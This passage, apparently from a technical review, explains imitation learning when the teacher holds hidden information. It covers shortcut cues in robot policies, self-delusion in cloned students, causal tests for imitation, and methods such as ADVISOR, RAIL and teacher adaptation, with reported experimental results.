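Gerigk and colleagues found that when two rules fit the data equally well, the pretrained model inside the policy strongly affects which one the student learns. One small policy, SmolVLA, never followed the camera in this test, though it completed only 10% of the tasks. With an earlier version of its vision-language model and the same demonstrations, it followed the camera in 45% of trials. A vision-language model's scores on general benchmarks did not predict whether the robot would take shortcuts.

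A method called task scrubbing reduced the problem. A small classifier is trained to predict the task from the model's visual features, while the visual part of the model is trained to make those predictions fail. Because the visual features keep changing, the instruction becomes the more reliable guide to the task. Task scrubbing cut π0's shortcuts from 99% to 0% and raised its success on conflicting trials from 0% to 48%, with almost no loss on familiar ones. It was less reliable with the newer π0.5, which still took the shortcut about 90% of the time in one of three training runs.

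After scrubbing, a new classifier could still predict the task from the visual features, but the model no longer relied on that information. Testing what a student represents therefore does not show what it acts on. Scrubbing also requires task labels, and Gerigk and colleagues chose its strength using trials in which the camera and instruction conflicted. A developer could not have run those trials without already suspecting the camera.

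A policy can also use words as shortcuts. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the robot policy GR00T-N1.6 went for the right target 100% of the time when instructions gave its location and 5% of the time when they gave a property such as its colour. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so 5% indicates that the policy had learned a wrong rule. It had connected the word "red" with a particular movement, which it made regardless of where the red object was. *LangForce* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which the scene almost determines the goal during training, so the policy learns to ignore the instruction.

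In all these experiments, the robots received both the camera image and the instruction, so the true cause was available to them. The researchers could detect the shortcut because they knew the right action and could create cases where the cue and the true cause pointed to different actions. They often could not have built that test if the teacher's reasons had been hidden.

### Shortcuts that come from the teacher

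The teachers so far acted for good reasons, but a teacher that is a trained model may also rely on the wrong cues. In *When Teachers Mislead*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2026) study on-policy distillation of language and vision-language models, in which a larger model scores each token the student writes. They argue that some of these scores reflect the teacher's general habits, such as a preference for stock phrases, and have little to do with the question or picture.

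They find such scores by comparing the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each token twice, once with the question and picture and once without them. If the difference between teacher and student barely changes, the score probably does not depend on the input. They then leave out tokens for which the difference is large and barely changes, since these would affect the student most. For a student with 2 billion parameters, this added 3.5 points to the average score on tests of visual understanding, which reached 54.0, and 3.1 points on tests of visual reasoning, which reached 63.5.

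This is indirect evidence that students pick up shortcuts from their teachers. Jiang and colleagues did not test cases where a cue and a cause conflict, and leaving out large, uninformative corrections could make training more stable whether or not they contained a shortcut. Their results do suggest that on-policy imitation cannot correct a habit the teacher shares. The teacher's labels for the situations a student reaches can correct the student's reliance on a brake light because the teacher does not use the light.

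## Students that mistake their own actions for the teacher's

A student that cannot see the hidden context may still be able to infer it. In recordings, the teacher's actions are good evidence about the context, because the teacher knew it when choosing them. A cloned student treats its own actions as the same kind of evidence, even though it chose them without knowing the context. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this self-delusion.

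*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down when the road is icy, even if they can't see the ice. A car trained on recordings of these drivers has no forecast. If it happens to be driving fast, it may infer that there is no ice, because the recorded drivers drove fast only when there was none. In the brake-light problem, by contrast, the student could see the real reason for braking but relied on something else.

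### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues explain self-delusion with a game. One box contains a prize and another contains a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The teacher knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. The recordings show which box the teacher opened and what was in it, but not what the teacher knew. A student can predict these recordings as well as anyone could once it learns that the teacher opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

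Now the student plays. It has no reason to prefer either box, so it picks the left one at random. Suppose it then updates its belief, meaning the probability it gives to each hidden context, as if it had watched the teacher open the left box. Bayes' rule gives

P(prize left | opened left) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

where 1 and 0 are the teacher's probabilities of opening the left box when the prize is on the left and on the right. The student has in effect tossed a coin and become certain of winning. It would have been just as certain if it had picked the right box.

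The correct calculation uses the student's own probability of opening the left box, which is ½ wherever the prize is:

P(prize left | do(open left)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

Like turning on a sprinkler by hand, the student's choice is no evidence about the hidden cause, so the student should expect a prize half the time.

The recordings alone do not show which calculation is right. Ortega and colleagues point out that certainty would be correct if the choice of box came first and determined where the prize was. For example, a host might slip the prize into whichever box the player chose. The recordings would look the same, so the student also needs to know that the prize was in place before the teacher chose.

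For a student that knows this, Ortega and colleagues show that the correct procedure is equivalent to Thompson sampling, a standard method for acting under uncertainty:

1. Guess the hidden context at random, in proportion to the current belief.
2. Do what the teacher would do if the guess were right.
3. Discard the guess, and update the belief using only what happens next.

Steps 1 and 2 give the same action probabilities as policy averaging, but step 3 changes the average as evidence comes in. Ortega and colleagues report that the student's policy converges to the teacher's under broad conditions. Vuorio and colleagues add that it may not converge as fast as possible, and that the fastest convergence could require active exploration. A student that follows this procedure only does what the teacher would do in some context, so in the parcel example it would still never check.

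### Two beliefs from the same history

Swamy and colleagues compare the two ways of updating over a whole episode. Write world(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c) for the probability that action aᵢ in situation sᵢ leads to situation sᵢ₊₁ when the context is c. A student that treats its past actions as the teacher's has the off-policy belief

P(c | h) ∝ P(c) × Π teacher(aᵢ | sᵢ, c) × world(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and Π means that we multiply over all the steps so far. A student that treats them as its own has the on-policy belief

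P(c | h) ∝ P(c) × Π world(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

The only difference is the factor teacher(aᵢ | sᵢ, c). Both students then act by averaging the teacher's action probabilities over their beliefs.

Behavioural cloning leads to the off-policy belief because its data come from the teacher. The clone with the lowest loss weights each context by how often it occurs with the same history in the training data. In the teacher's recordings, a history full of left turns usually means the teacher had a reason to go left. If the histories come from the student's own attempts, its turns depend only on what it has observed, so they add no evidence about the context beyond those observations. More recordings of the teacher or a larger network would only bring the clone closer to the off-policy belief.

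Suppose a machine has two levers, or "arms", one of which is correct for the whole episode. The teacher knows which, but pulls the other 5% of the time. After each pull, a signal indicates whether the arm was correct, and the signal is wrong 30% of the time. A student pulls arm A, which happens to be the wrong one, and gets a negative signal. The off-policy calculation is

A correct: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.1425

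B correct: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.0175

so the student's belief that A is correct is 0.1425 / 0.16, or 0.89. The on-policy calculation leaves out 0.95 and 0.05, and gives 0.30. The off-policy student has just received evidence against A and has become more confident in it. It will pull A again with a probability of 0.85, compared with 0.32 for the on-policy student. Further negative signals don't help:

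| Pulls of A, each followed by a negative signal | Off-policy belief in A | On-policy belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.07 |

Each pull of A multiplies the off-policy student's odds on A by 19 (0.95/0.05), while each negative signal divides them by only 2.3 (0.70/0.30). With two arms, if the teacher errs less often than the signal, a student that has settled on the wrong arm gets more false evidence from its own pulls, on average, than true evidence from the signals. If the teacher errs more often, the signals eventually correct the student. A more reliable teacher can therefore produce a worse student. Vuorio and colleagues similarly expect the most delusion when the teacher is deterministic and the world is noisy.

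If the teacher never errs, the student may also reach situations that its training data doesn't cover. In the lighthouse corridor, a student trained only on the teacher's own trips picks a direction at random and keeps going, because in the recordings a step to the right meant that the goal was on the right. Half the time it reaches the wrong end, and because no recording includes this situation, it hasn't learned to turn round.

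### Latching in experiments

Latching means repeating an earlier action regardless of feedback. Ortega and colleagues show it in a game with five arms, where the best arm pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. The teacher pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The paper shows three students that treated their own actions as the teacher's, and two of them settled on a wrong arm. One of those two chose arm 3 on 19 of its 20 pulls, although only 5 of the 20 paid out and the best arm was arm 1. All three students that treated their actions as interventions were mostly pulling arm 1 by the end.

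Swamy and colleagues ran a larger version with five arms and many combinations of teacher error and signal noise. They let each student play for 2,000 steps, averaged the results over 100 trials, and checked whether it ended up making more mistakes than the teacher. The on-policy student matched the teacher in every combination except those where the signal was wrong exactly half the time and so carried no information. The off-policy student matched the teacher in some combinations and failed in others, and a slight change in teacher error or signal noise could decide the result. It succeeded over a wider range of signal noise when the teacher made more mistakes, as the two-armed calculation suggests. Where it failed, it typically picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so it was right in one episode out of five.

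These students did not have to learn anything from recordings. The researchers gave them the teacher's exact policy and computed their beliefs with Bayes' rule, with or without the teacher's factor. This rules out poor training and too little data as causes of the failures.

Swamy and colleagues also trained neural networks to control simulated robots. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, had to run at a target speed that changed from episode to episode. The teacher knew the target, and the student saw only whether it was currently running too fast or too slowly. A student could in principle work out the target from its recent speeds and these signals. But cloned students that saw the last five time steps did worse than those that saw only the present. DAgger students showed no such sharp decline, and with enough time the ones with a history predicted the teacher's actions better. Results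 were similar for the ant, a four-legged robot.

This is weaker evidence of self-delusion than the five-armed experiment. The history included the student's last four actions, so the previous-action shortcut could also explain why the history made the clones perform worse. DAgger would help in either case.

### When on-policy imitation succeeds

A student that starts without the teacher's hidden information cannot match the teacher from the first step, so Swamy and colleagues ask whether it can match the teacher's average reward per step in a long enough episode. They call a problem asymptotically realisable if the student's history eventually lets it act as the teacher would. They prove that on-policy imitation can match the teacher's average reward in such problems if two conditions hold.

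**Identifiability** requires that the student's observations eventually reveal whatever the teacher's choices depend on. In the five-armed game, a signal that is wrong half the time breaks this condition, and no method of imitation can repair it. Formally, the context must become clear whichever available policy the student follows. The dark maze would not meet this requirement because it stays dark unless the student uses the switch.

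Identifiability is also harder if the hidden facts keep changing. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) prove that if the hidden state changes at random at every step, a longer memory may not help a student imitate the teacher, because old observations give no information about the present state. They also added random noise to the movements of a simulated walking humanoid. DAgger did not benefit from a longer memory, and at higher noise levels it did worse than reinforcement learning without a teacher.

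Early mistakes must be recoverable without too much loss of reward. Swamy and colleagues' bound for on-policy imitation multiplies the student's error by a constant, the most reward the teacher could lose in recovering from any single mistake. If a mistake is permanent, this loss can be as large as the reward for the whole episode, and the bound is of little use. In the game with the poisoned doors, the student learns what is behind a door by opening it, but by then it has lost the points and the game is over.

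The bound for off-policy imitation instead adds up all the errors from the start of the episode. Swamy and colleagues show that this can be far worse with the example of a student that walks along a cliff and steps off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Its error rate falls towards zero, but the chance that it is still on the cliff after 99 steps is 1 in 100. This example has no hidden state, so a student can fail simply because it can't recover from its mistakes.

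### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that produces the on-policy belief without anyone having to write down a causal model:

1. Choose a hidden context at random and show it only to the teacher.
2. Have the student predict what the teacher would do, and sample its own action from that prediction.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done, and train the student to give that action a higher probability.
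4. Discard the teacher's answer, carry out the student's action, and let the world respond.
5. Train the student to predict the response as well, and continue from the new situation.

Ortega and colleagues call step 3 counterfactual teaching because the student learns from an action that nobody carried out. The student's history contains only its own actions, which it chose without seeing the context. They prove that a sufficiently flexible student with the lowest loss then treats its past actions as interventions. In the two-armed game, the teacher would keep answering "B" while the student pulled A. Over many episodes, the student would learn that having pulled A is no evidence of which arm is correct.

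Steps 2 to 4 closely resemble DAgger. When nothing is hidden, DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks if the student can predict the teacher perfectly. But Ortega and colleagues argue that when the context is hidden, the bias remains no matter how flexible the student is or how much data it has.

Recordings can't replace the teacher here. Suppose a recording begins with the teacher pulling B, but the student samples A. The recording does not show what would have happened after A. Another recording that begins with A can't fill the gap, because the correct arm may have been different in that one. Even a dataset with every possible sequence would have this problem.

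Vuorio and colleagues found an exception. If the context stays fixed and each recording is long enough to include every action in every situation many times, the recording shows how the world responds in that context. In the five-armed game, for example, a very long recording would show which arm pays out most. A student could then compare the results of its own actions with each recording, without treating its choice of actions as evidence, and copy the teacher from the recordings that fit best. Vuorio and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct policy from infinitely many, infinitely long recordings. But the teacher has to make mistakes, since a perfect teacher would never show what the other arms do. Their practical method instead has the student explore the real environment, so it needs no further answers from the teacher.

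### Language models and their own words

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it was, so the model may then treat the name as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and repeat the claim with more confidence. Unlike the confident guess about a refund, this guess also changes what the model predicts afterwards.

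Ortega and colleagues argue that a language model should treat the user's words as observations and its own words as interventions, whereas ordinary training treats both the same way. They expect the difference to be small when the conversation contains enough information to determine the hidden facts. Neither they nor Douglas and colleagues measured this difference in a full-scale language model.

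Douglas and colleagues did test a small one, on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed. The teacher knew the whole code, so the lock always opened in the recordings, and the student learned to expect the same after its own guesses. The researchers then trained it on its own games, with failures labelled as failures. Their measure of delusion, the KL divergence between its predictions of success and the truth, fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. It had learned not to assume success, but it still didn't know the code. This training needed no teacher, only a record of whether each attempt had worked.

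On-policy distillation also trains a language model on its own text, so it should reduce self-delusion for the same reason counterfactual teaching does. But it does not give the student the facts that only the teacher can see. Hossain and colleagues found that some loss remains whenever the teacher uses information the student cannot recover, and this also applies when the student trains on its own text.

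Recent theory gives another reason to prefer on-policy training. An earlier proof showed that cloning is, in the worst case, as good as any on-policy method if the teacher is reliable and the student can represent its policy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead supposes that the teacher takes a random wrong action with probability η at each step. The number of recordings the student needs to match what the teacher would do without this noise can then grow in proportion to 1/(1 − η)ᴴ over H steps. At η = 20%, for example, only about one recording in 1,000 is free of errors for 31 steps. If the student can query the noisy teacher in situations it reaches itself, the number of episodes it needs grows no faster than a power of H.

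In the main experiment, small models added 31 numbers step by step, and everything the noisy teacher wrote after its first error was corrupted. The models learned nothing from cloning or from standard on-policy distillation. The method that worked had the student always write its most probable token instead of sampling, which kept random errors out of the text the teacher had to continue. The teacher was unreliable rather than better informed, so this is not evidence about self-delusion, but it does show that on-policy training can fail if the student's text is too poor for the teacher's labels to be useful.

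Two other recent papers describe similar limits. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) compares on-policy and off-policy context distillation. On-policy training worked better when the model already solved more than 60% of the problems without the extra information in its prompt. When the model started from low accuracy, on-policy training was much less effective than off-policy training, because the model rarely produced the behaviour it was supposed to learn. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) notes that a language model acting over many turns can reach situations where its teacher cannot guide it reliably.

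### The right rule with the wrong beliefs

In Swamy and colleagues' five-armed experiment, every student had an exact copy of the teacher's rule for choosing an arm given the context. The off-policy students failed only because they were wrong about the context. They acted as the teacher would have in an episode with a different context, and with the same confidence.

This complicates the tests of intent, one of which was whether the student stops relying on a cue after seeing it fail several times. A latching student would fail, since it keeps pulling the same arm no matter how many negative signals it gets. But an agent that wanted the reward and had the same false belief would also keep pulling that arm. It could even count as intending to get the reward under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which depends on what the agent believes. So latching is not good evidence that the student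 lacks the teacher's goal.

A better test is to reveal the hidden context to the student in the middle of an episode. If the student has the teacher's rule but a false belief about the context, it should switch to the correct arm at once. If it has only learned to repeat its last action, it will keep choosing the same arm. Swamy and colleagues came close to this test in their ant experiment, where they revealed the target speed after 200 steps. Every student's error then fell, so lack of information had been part of the problem. The on-policy students' error fell further, which suggests that the clones had also learned something worse than the teacher's rule.

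Passing this test would still not show that a student has the teacher's goal, because the teacher's rule does not include finding out which arm is correct.

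## Making the teacher's behaviour learnable

A student that lacks some of its teacher's information can still do as well as the teacher if the missing facts do not affect the outcome or the student can work them out. When neither is true, researchers have tried changing the training objective, the teacher or the demonstrations. These remedies often raise the student's score, but they differ in where the student's goal comes from. A remedy might restore the teacher's goal, add a goal that an engineer specifies separately as a reward, or weaken the teacher until the student can copy it.

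### A test for when copying works

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a test for whether a student can match its teacher's rewards. It uses a causal graph and, for a single action, has three steps:

1. Draw everything that influences the teacher's action and the reward, including what the student cannot see.
2. Delete the arrows that lead out of the action. Any connection that remains between action and reward runs through their causes.
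3. Look for a set of features, Z, that the student can see and that blocks all these connections. Once Z is known, the action should carry no further information about the reward.

They call such a set π-backdoor admissible. They prove that the graph guarantees successful imitation if and only if one exists, and that the student should then copy the teacher's action probabilities given Z. Plain cloning meets this condition when the student sees everything the teacher's action depends on.

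Their example of a graph that fails uses drone recordings of motorway traffic. The student sees the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver reacts to. In the graph, arrows run from the light to both the driver's action and the reward, and nothing the student sees blocks this connection. In a simplified version, the traffic, the light and the action each have the value 0 or 1. The driver earns 1 point for choosing 1 when the traffic and light match, or for choosing 0 when they differ. The light is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the traffic is doing, so every student averages 0.5 points.

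If we delete the arrow from the light to the reward, the driver still reacts to the light, but the light no longer affects how well the drive goes. The student still can't predict the driver's individual actions any better, but it gets the same rewards by choosing each action as often as the driver did in similar traffic. For example, a driver might choose between two equally good routes based on which song is on the radio. A student that can't hear the radio loses nothing by choosing at random. In the parcel example, the hidden fact determines both where the teacher goes and whether it finds the parcel, so the graph doesn't allow the student to match the teacher's rewards this way.

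If a graph fails the test, imitation fails in some world with that graph, but not necessarily in all of them. In one case Zhang and colleagues describe, the graph fails, yet the teacher and a student that always takes the same action both average a reward of 0.82. The researchers can discover this from the recorded probabilities, which in this case include the reward. But this student ignores everything the teacher responded to, so matching a teacher's rewards is not evidence that a student shares the teacher's reasons.

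The test can also show that a student should ignore something it sees. In a simulation based on the motorway recordings, the student could see a car to the left braking. That car's driver reacted to the hidden tail light and to the weather, and the weather affected the reward. Using the left-hand car therefore created a misleading link between action and reward. Zhang and colleagues found that the distance between the student's and the teacher's reward distributions was 0.29 when the student used every feature and 0.002 when it ignored the left-hand car.

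Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extend the test to a series of actions. They start with the last action and work backwards, assuming at each step that the student already controls the later ones. Each action must either pass the test or stop affecting the reward once the student controls the later actions. Suppose a driver chooses a lane after hearing a traffic report, and a sign further on gives the same information. A student without a radio can't copy the first choice, but that choice may no longer matter if the student later changes lane according to the sign.

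Kumor and colleagues prove that this version is also necessary and sufficient. They generated 10,000 random worlds in which a later action could make up for an earlier one. Students that used the features the test selected came within 0.04 percentage points of the teacher's reward on average, which is about the sampling error. Students that used everything they could see were off by 0.26 points.

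Both tests require someone to draw the causal graph first. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) shows how much the graph can matter in a simulated maze. The teacher controlled a four-legged robot and knew which way its body was facing. The student had a compass instead, and a hidden wind affected both the compass and the robot's movement. According to the graph, the student should ignore the compass. In a medium-sized maze, the teacher reached the goal in 88% of trials. When the wind changed after training, four standard imitation methods never reached the goal, while versions that ignored the compass succeeded in 74% to 91% of trials.

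Strictly, this graph fails the test because the robot's direction is hidden, but its position, joint angles and speed gave the student enough information. Tagor and colleagues found that when the wind behaved as it had in the recordings, methods that used the compass performed about as well as those that ignored it, so testing the student under its training conditions would not have revealed the problem.

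### When the student can recover the information

Kumor and colleagues also describe a student that lacks one of the teacher's senses but can get the same information another way. The teacher is a human driver who reacts to car horns, and the student has cameras but no microphone. If the cameras cover the front, back and side, the student can see the situations that make other drivers sound their horns and can match the teacher exactly. In a simplified version, removing the side camera cuts the best possible average reward from 1 to 0.5.

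The driving student in *Learning by Cheating* succeeded for a similar reason, since its camera showed much of what was on its teacher's map. Chen and colleagues tested parts of their method separately, in a town and weather that the student had not trained on:

| How the camera-based student learned | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Copied the autopilot directly | 20% |
| Copied the map-reading teacher on recorded drives | 16% |
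| Same teacher, also labelling situations the student reached | 64% |
| Same teacher, labelling every possible command on recorded drives | 96% |
| Both kinds of extra label | 100% |

The better-informed teacher helped only once it supplied labels that a recording does not contain, such as what to do after a steering error or if the command changed to "turn right" in the middle of a left turn.

The student also performed about as well as its teacher in dense traffic. In a newer version of the simulator, in familiar weather, it completed 51% of routes and the teacher 46%. On empty streets in unfamiliar weather, however, it completed 70% and the teacher 100%. Those streets had no traffic that the camera could have failed to show, so the student was probably misreading unfamiliar images.

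Chen and colleagues also tried to recover the teacher's information more literally, using one network to reconstruct the map from the camera image and another to drive from the reconstruction. This approach completed at most 65% of routes in tests where the main method completed every route, because slightly unusual images produced faulty maps. The student needed only the parts of the map that affected its driving.

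A robot can also infer hidden facts from the results of its own movements. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, trained a four-legged robot to walk in simulation. One network received facts such as the friction of the ground, the robot's load and the strength of its motors, and compressed them into eight numbers. The walking policy, trained by reinforcement learning, used these numbers to choose its actions. Another network then learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of the robot's movements and commands. It trained on walks in which the policy used its estimates, so its data included the stumbles that bad estimates cause.

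In simulated tests, the robot succeeded 76.2% of the time with the true values, 73.5% with its own estimates and 52.1% without adapting. It then walked on real ground with no further training. The eight numbers summarise how the hidden facts affect walking, so the robot does not have to distinguish a heavy load from weak motors if both require the same steps.

Walking also gives the robot the evidence it needs, since its legs move differently on ice than on gravel. In the parcel example and the dark maze, the student has to take an extra action to get the information, and the teacher never takes that action, so a better camera-reading network or a longer memory would not be enough.

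### Imitating only where the student can

One response is to imitate the teacher in situations where the student can match it, and learn from rewards elsewhere. Weihs and colleagues call their version ADVISOR, for Adaptive Insubordination. In each situation s, the student's loss is

w(s) × (imitation loss) + (1 − w(s)) × (reinforcement learning loss)

The weight w(s) should be close to 1 where the best possible copy agrees with the teacher, and close to 0 where it does not. Nobody knows the best possible copy in advance, so ADVISOR estimates it with an auxiliary actor, an extra output of the student's network that learns only by imitation. The weight is then

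w(s) = exp(−α × KL(teacher ‖ auxiliary actor))

where α sets how quickly the weight falls. If the teacher always takes one particular action, this is the auxiliary actor's probability of that action, raised to the power α. In the game with the poisoned doors, the auxiliary actor gives each unlocked door a probability of 1/3. With α = 4, the weight is (1/3)⁴, or about 0.01, so the student learns almost entirely from rewards. If the auxiliary actor gave the teacher's action a probability of 0.99, the weight would be 0.96.

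This was enough to solve the poisoned doors. In the dark maze, ADVISOR scored 0.80, while every other method scored 0, including a fixed mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. The two losses probably help each other here. Imitation has little weight in the dark, so the student is free to try the switch. Once the lights are on, imitation teaches it the way across, so using the switch starts earning rewards.

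Weihs and colleagues also tested ADVISOR in realistic simulated homes. It reached given coordinates 88% of the time, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. When the task was to find a named object, ADVISOR learned faster but ended slightly behind reinforcement learning, with a success rate of 30% compared with 32%.

ADVISOR may work less well when the student has a good but imperfect cue. In the parcel example, the auxiliary actor learns to follow the lamp with probability 0.9. With α = 4, the imitation weight is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, when the lamp is right, and close to zero when it is wrong. Imitation therefore teaches the student to follow the lamp almost every time. If the two losses are on similar scales, the effect of imitation is much stronger than the incentive to check, because checking would raise the average reward by only 0.05. The student would probably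 never check and would get an average reward of 0.90.

ADVISOR gives the student a new goal rather than recovering the teacher's. The student learns to light the maze because the researchers rewarded it for getting across. The teacher's labels would not have led it to the switch. If the reward differed from what the teacher was trying to do, the student would follow the teacher in some situations and the reward in others.

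### Changing the teacher

The simplest way to change a teacher is to take away some of its privileged information. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) argues that teachers in the CARLA simulator can drive well and still teach badly. They react to road users that the student can't see, and they drive dangerously close to others because they know everyone's exact speed. The researchers made the teacher respond only to what the student's sensors could detect. They also gave the student fuller information about its route, and their system achieved the best results on CARLA at the time. This approach works if an engineer knows which privileged information causes the bad teaching.

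Other methods adjust the teacher during training. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2021) does this to increase the rewards that the student earns. In one of its tasks, pressing a button reveals the location of a tiger that the student can't otherwise see. A teacher that already knows the location has no reason to press the button, but a teacher adjusted to improve its student's rewards learns to press it.

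Messikommer and colleagues train the teacher on its own rewards but subtract a penalty wherever the student would act differently:

reward − λ × KL(teacher ‖ student)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The teacher therefore learns to avoid situations in which the student can't follow it. A second term changes the teacher's network directly, moving its actions towards the student's. Producing a camera image for every step would be slow, so another network predicts from the teacher's own inputs what the student would do.

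The first experiment with the penalty used a maze in which the teacher could distinguish safe cells from lava and the student could not. Without the penalty, the teacher went through the maze, and its students failed. With it, the teacher went round the outside, and its students reached the goal in every test.

They also trained a simulated drone to fly between pillars. All the teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time, but plain clones succeeded only 5% of the time because the drone often flew in directions its camera wasn't facing. The adapted teacher learned to point the camera where the drone was going, and its student succeeded 46% of the time. The same method without the adaptation reached 38%, so part of the gain came from other features, such as layers that teacher and student shared. On a third task, an arm learned to open a drawer without blocking the camera's view of the handle.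 The paper's table gives the student's success rate as 88%, compared with 61% without adaptation, but the text gives the student's rate as 77%.

A penalty of this kind could teach the student to check for the parcel. If the teacher goes straight to the correct shelf, it earns 1 point minus an average penalty of about 0.33λ, because the student can't predict which shelf it will choose. If the teacher checks first, both see the parcel, and the student can copy everything that follows. Once the student has also learned to copy the check, the teacher earns 0.95 with no penalty. Checking then earns the teacher more whenever λ is above about 0.15, even though it gives the teacher no new information. With a smaller λ, the teacher keeps going straight to the shelf and the student never sees a check.

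### Hiding the private information

Instead of penalising the teacher for using private information, training can hide that information from the teacher's policy. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*, describe an early version of this method, and they develop it further in *RAIL* (2026), short for Representation-Aligned Imitation Learning. It repeats three steps:

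1. Let the teacher act, and record what both teacher and student would observe in each situation.
2. Train two encoders, networks that turn the teacher's and the student's observations into lists of numbers. The two lists should match for the same situation and differ for different ones.
3. Train one policy by reinforcement learning on the output of the teacher's encoder, without letting this training change either encoder.

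After training, the student uses the same policy as the teacher, but with its own encoder. The encoders tend to drop information that only the teacher has, because it does not help their two lists match. Step 3 keeps this information out by not letting rewards change the encoders. When the researchers did let rewards change them, the information returned because it was useful to the teacher, and the student's success on one task fell from 100% to 28%.

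In that task, Corners, an agent starts in the middle of a grid and has to reach one of the four corners. Only the teacher sees which corner is the target. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees obstacles on all sides, and the student has to turn to look for them. In CollectHealth, the teacher knows where boxes are in a room, while the student has a camera with a limited view. In QuarterCheetah, the student controls a simulated runner from partly masked images. The students' results were:

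| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah (total reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| Penalising the teacher | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

The third row uses Messikommer and colleagues' method, which gave up some of the teacher's performance to help the student. In QuarterCheetah, it cut the teacher's reward from 2,187 to 963. When students received the same information as their teachers, all the older methods matched or approached the teachers' results, so the information gap explains most of those methods' failures.

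Mammadov and colleagues tested what the encoder had hidden by training another network to predict the target corner from the teacher's encoded observation at the start. The network was right 25.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance, but it predicted the agent's own position perfectly. So the RAIL teacher had to search for the target as its student would. The researchers do not prove that the encoder always hides everything the student lacks, and the method needs matched observations from both agents.

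RAIL weakens the teacher until the student can copy it. The teacher's extra information still helps to train the encoders, but the policy can no longer use it to choose a corner. Warrington and colleagues' method and the penalty also limit the teacher, but less completely. In all three, training still favours the highest-reward behaviour that a student could copy. The teacher may therefore learn to look around, press the button or search the corners, as someone with the same goal but less information would.

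This comes closer than ADVISOR to restoring the teacher's goal, because one reward shapes the behaviour of both teacher and student. But the student still learns to copy actions, and those actions serve the goal because the researchers retrained the teacher on a reward they already had. They could not retrain the teacher this way if it were a person or an old recording of one.

### Using the teacher as a guide

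A student might also use what it learns from the teacher to decide where to explore, without having to end up acting like the teacher. Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, train two students. The follower imitates the teacher, with all the usual problems. The explorer learns from rewards, and gets a bonus for reaching situations in which the follower would do well. If V is the reward that the follower can expect from a given situation onwards, a bonus of this kind for moving from s to s′ is

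γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ, at or just below 1, discounts later rewards.

The dark maze shows why this could help. A clone scored 0 in the dark but 0.88 in a lit maze, so V rises by almost 0.9 when the lights come on. An explorer that presses the switch by accident gets this bonus at once, before crossing the lava. The follower has never learned to use the switch, but its success in the light means the explorer is rewarded for pressing it.

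The bonuses largely cancel over a whole episode, since the explorer loses them if it returns to a worse situation. They therefore do not change which policy is best, which is a standard result in reinforcement learning. If the teacher has misleading habits, the explorer may learn more slowly, but with enough exploration it can still find the best policy for the information it has. The explorer picks up the teacher's goal only where that goal agrees with the reward.

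This guidance works only if the follower's prospects improve on the way to the goal. In the game with the poisoned doors, the follower has never learned the code, so entering the first few correct symbols doesn't change how well it would do. The explorer would still have to find the code by chance.

### Distilling or learning from rewards

A developer who has a reward may not need a teacher. In the results above, reinforcement learning without a teacher beat DAgger on three of the four tasks. It solved Corners completely, while students that imitated the informed teacher did little better than guessing. But DAgger did slightly better in CollectHealth, 84% to 78%. There the student had to learn from camera images, which is slow when the only feedback is a reward.

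*To Distill or Decide?* (Song and colleagues) finds that the choice between distillation and reinforcement learning depends largely on how randomly the hidden state changes. If it changes predictably, the student can estimate it well from many imperfect observations, and distillation gives most of the benefit of reinforcement learning with less computation. If it changes at random, the student's estimate is poor even with a long memory. Reinforcement learning can find actions that work well despite this uncertainty, but the teacher's labels don't account for it because the teacher sees the hidden state.

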